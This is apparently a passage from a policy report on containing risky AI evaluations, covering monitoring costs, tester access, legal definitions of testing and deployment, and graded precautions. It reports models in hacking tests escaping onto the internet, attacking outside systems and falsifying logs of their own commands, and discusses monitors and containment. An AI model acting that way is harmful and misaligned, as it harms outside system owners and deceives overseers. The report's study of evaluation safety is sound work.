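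Recognising a real incident is difficult in a hacking exercise, where almost everything the model does looks suspicious. Irregular found that the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of rounds of action. If a monitor caught every real incident and raised a false alarm in only 1% of safe runs, 10,000 runs with one real incident would produce about 100 false alarms and one real one. At half an hour each, staff would need about 50 hours to check them. They might also start dismissing alarms, as OpenAI's staff did in June and as Anthropic's reviewers sometimes did with warnings about faulty training tasks.

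Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete thousands of simulations for a developer. If the developer wants more checks but keeps the same deadline, testers will have to run fewer simulations or check them less thoroughly. A longer deadline would be a less burdensome precaution than a ban, though it might delay a release.

Keeping models off the internet can also make testing more expensive. Chris Canal, who runs EquiStamp, told Axios in July that making a harder cybersecurity test responsibly would mean buying information about unpublished software flaws. A single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the other buyers include the Russian and North Korean governments. One AI company suggested that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead, which would save the money but shift the risk to the software's owners.

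### Whether outside testers lost or gained

The halts delayed some outside tests, and the new rules give developers more say over how outsiders work. Testers who want internet access for an unreleased Claude model must now persuade Anthropic that they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes too far. This requirement is reasonable after what happened, but it also lets a company turn down a test that might embarrass it. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators already had to stay on good terms with companies, because companies give them access voluntarily.

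According to a *Financial Times* report relayed by TNW (*Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*), Anthropic did not let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release, although comparable American organisations did get access. The *Financial Times* described this as the first time a company had kept a major model from the institute before launch.

Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that the institute had tested models at several stages of development in earlier projects, and that Anthropic had used the findings to change its defences. The institute missed that chance with the latest model. Testers can still find problems after a release, but the company can then fix them only after the public has been exposed.

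Anthropic has not given a reason for the restriction. It may have been a response to the July incident, in which AISI's test let Mythos 5 onto the internet. British officials, however, reportedly feared that American companies were becoming more protectionist under pressure from their own government. The timing alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

METR got much better access. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) noted that on September 9 Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to METR, which had reviewed OpenAI's incident. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company. They can publish independently, but each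 works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Assessors inside a company can examine its training records, monitoring and security, but outside testers with a shared connection to the finished model cannot. Inside assessors may also be able to work in the developer's own sandboxes instead of setting up another that could fail. A few groups have therefore gained extensive access, while Anthropic's other evaluators still have less access and weaker rights to publish. If the favoured groups share a blind spot, fewer people can notice it.

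### How the law treats testing and release

Lawmakers have mostly accepted that testing needs lighter rules than release. Article 2 of the EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before the developer puts it on the market or into service. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment.

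The incidents of 2026 do not fit that distinction well. A hacking exercise on a practice network is simulated, but it can reach real systems through an open connection even when nobody intended a real-world test. Article 55 of the Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. A general ban on risky tests would conflict with that duty. The amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly delayed rules for high-risk systems and did not change the exclusion in Article 2.

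New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, defined "deploy" as using a frontier model or making it available to others, except to train, develop or evaluate it. Ordinary internal use therefore counted as deployment, but testing did not. Amendments in 2026 brought the Act much closer to California's SB 53, under which a company deploys a model only by making it available to a third party. Giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate the model doesn't count.

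Without these exceptions, the law would treat a company that gave METR an unfinished model as having deployed it, and the company would owe the public the same documents as for a full release. It might then decide not to involve METR at all.

SB 53 covers harm during testing mainly through its rules on reporting incidents. Developers must report a "critical safety incident", and the law recognises four kinds:

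- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk results in actual harm. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not apply if the deception happens in an evaluation designed to bring it out.

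The Hugging Face attack killed and injured nobody, and no published account suggests damage near $1 billion. It would most plausibly count because of deception, since agents had falsified records of their own commands. The exception for evaluations might not cover this, because ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking rather than to bring out deception. But someone would still have to decide whether the behaviour showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Cotra would probably say it did, and Newport that it didn't.

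The exception makes sense for an experiment like *Sleeper Agents*, where the deception is the purpose, but it would be a poor reason to keep quiet about a test that later affected outsiders. Lawmakers could keep tests exempt from the duties that come with release and still require developers to contain the tests and report any harm to third parties. The definitions of deployment and the exclusion in Article 2 determine which rules apply to a test, but not how well testers must contain it.

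### Bans and graded precautions

In October 2014, the US government imposed a broad pause on funding for research that could make influenza and the viruses that cause SARS and MERS more dangerous or easier to spread. The pause initially halted 21 projects, but on closer inspection the National Institutes of Health exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. In December 2017, the government replaced the pause with a system for reviewing proposals individually. The comparison with AI is imperfect. Testing a model can prevent a dangerous release, but these experiments could not, because nobody was about to release the altered viruses to the public.

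A similar choice arises when a few AI tests are much riskier than the rest. In this example, whose numbers are all invented, developers plan to release 1,000 models. As in the earlier example, each model has a 90% chance of release without a test and a 1% chance of causing a disaster if released, and a test has a 30% chance of stopping a dangerous release. The test itself has a 0.01% chance of causing a disaster for 900 of the models and a 0.5% chance for the other 100. The last row of the table assumes that tighter containment makes the riskier tests ten times safer but less realistic, so that they stop only 25% of dangerous releases.

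| Policy | Average number of disasters |
|---|---|
| Ban all the tests | 9.0 |
| Run all the tests as planned | 6.9 |
| Ban only the 100 riskier tests | 6.7 |
| Run the 100 riskier tests with tighter containment | 6.5 |

A complete ban has the worst result because it gives up 900 useful tests to avoid 100 bad ones. But forbidding the riskier tests is better than running every test as planned, so the case against a complete ban doesn't justify every test. Tighter containment has the best result here, even though the tests find less.

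Which policy is best depends on the assumed risks. If releasing the 100 riskier models were five times as dangerous, their tests would be worth running even without the tighter containment. If the release risk stayed at its original level but the models could defeat the tighter containment too, banning those tests would again be better than running them.

Developers have begun to match their precautions to what a model can do and which protections testers have removed. OpenAI requires monitoring for all tests that involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and its strictest security for Astra and for any cybersecurity work. Anthropic applies its full rules when outsiders run cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, but not when customers use a protected model such as Fable 5. Under these rules, a text-only experiment on a weak deceptive model does not have to meet the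 same standard as a hacking exercise with the strongest model.

Choosing the right grade for an untested model is difficult. Testers can start by assuming that it is more capable than the last one, and relax the precautions only when results justify it. AISI did the reverse when it kept a rule about internet access that had suited weaker models. A developer that needs results before a launch also has a reason to choose a low grade, and the staff who let OpenAI's tests continue in June were judging their own company's work.

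For some tests, no available sandbox may be good enough. Graded precautions would then forbid those tests, as a ban would, but only until someone built a better sandbox or found a safer way to answer the questions they were meant to answer.
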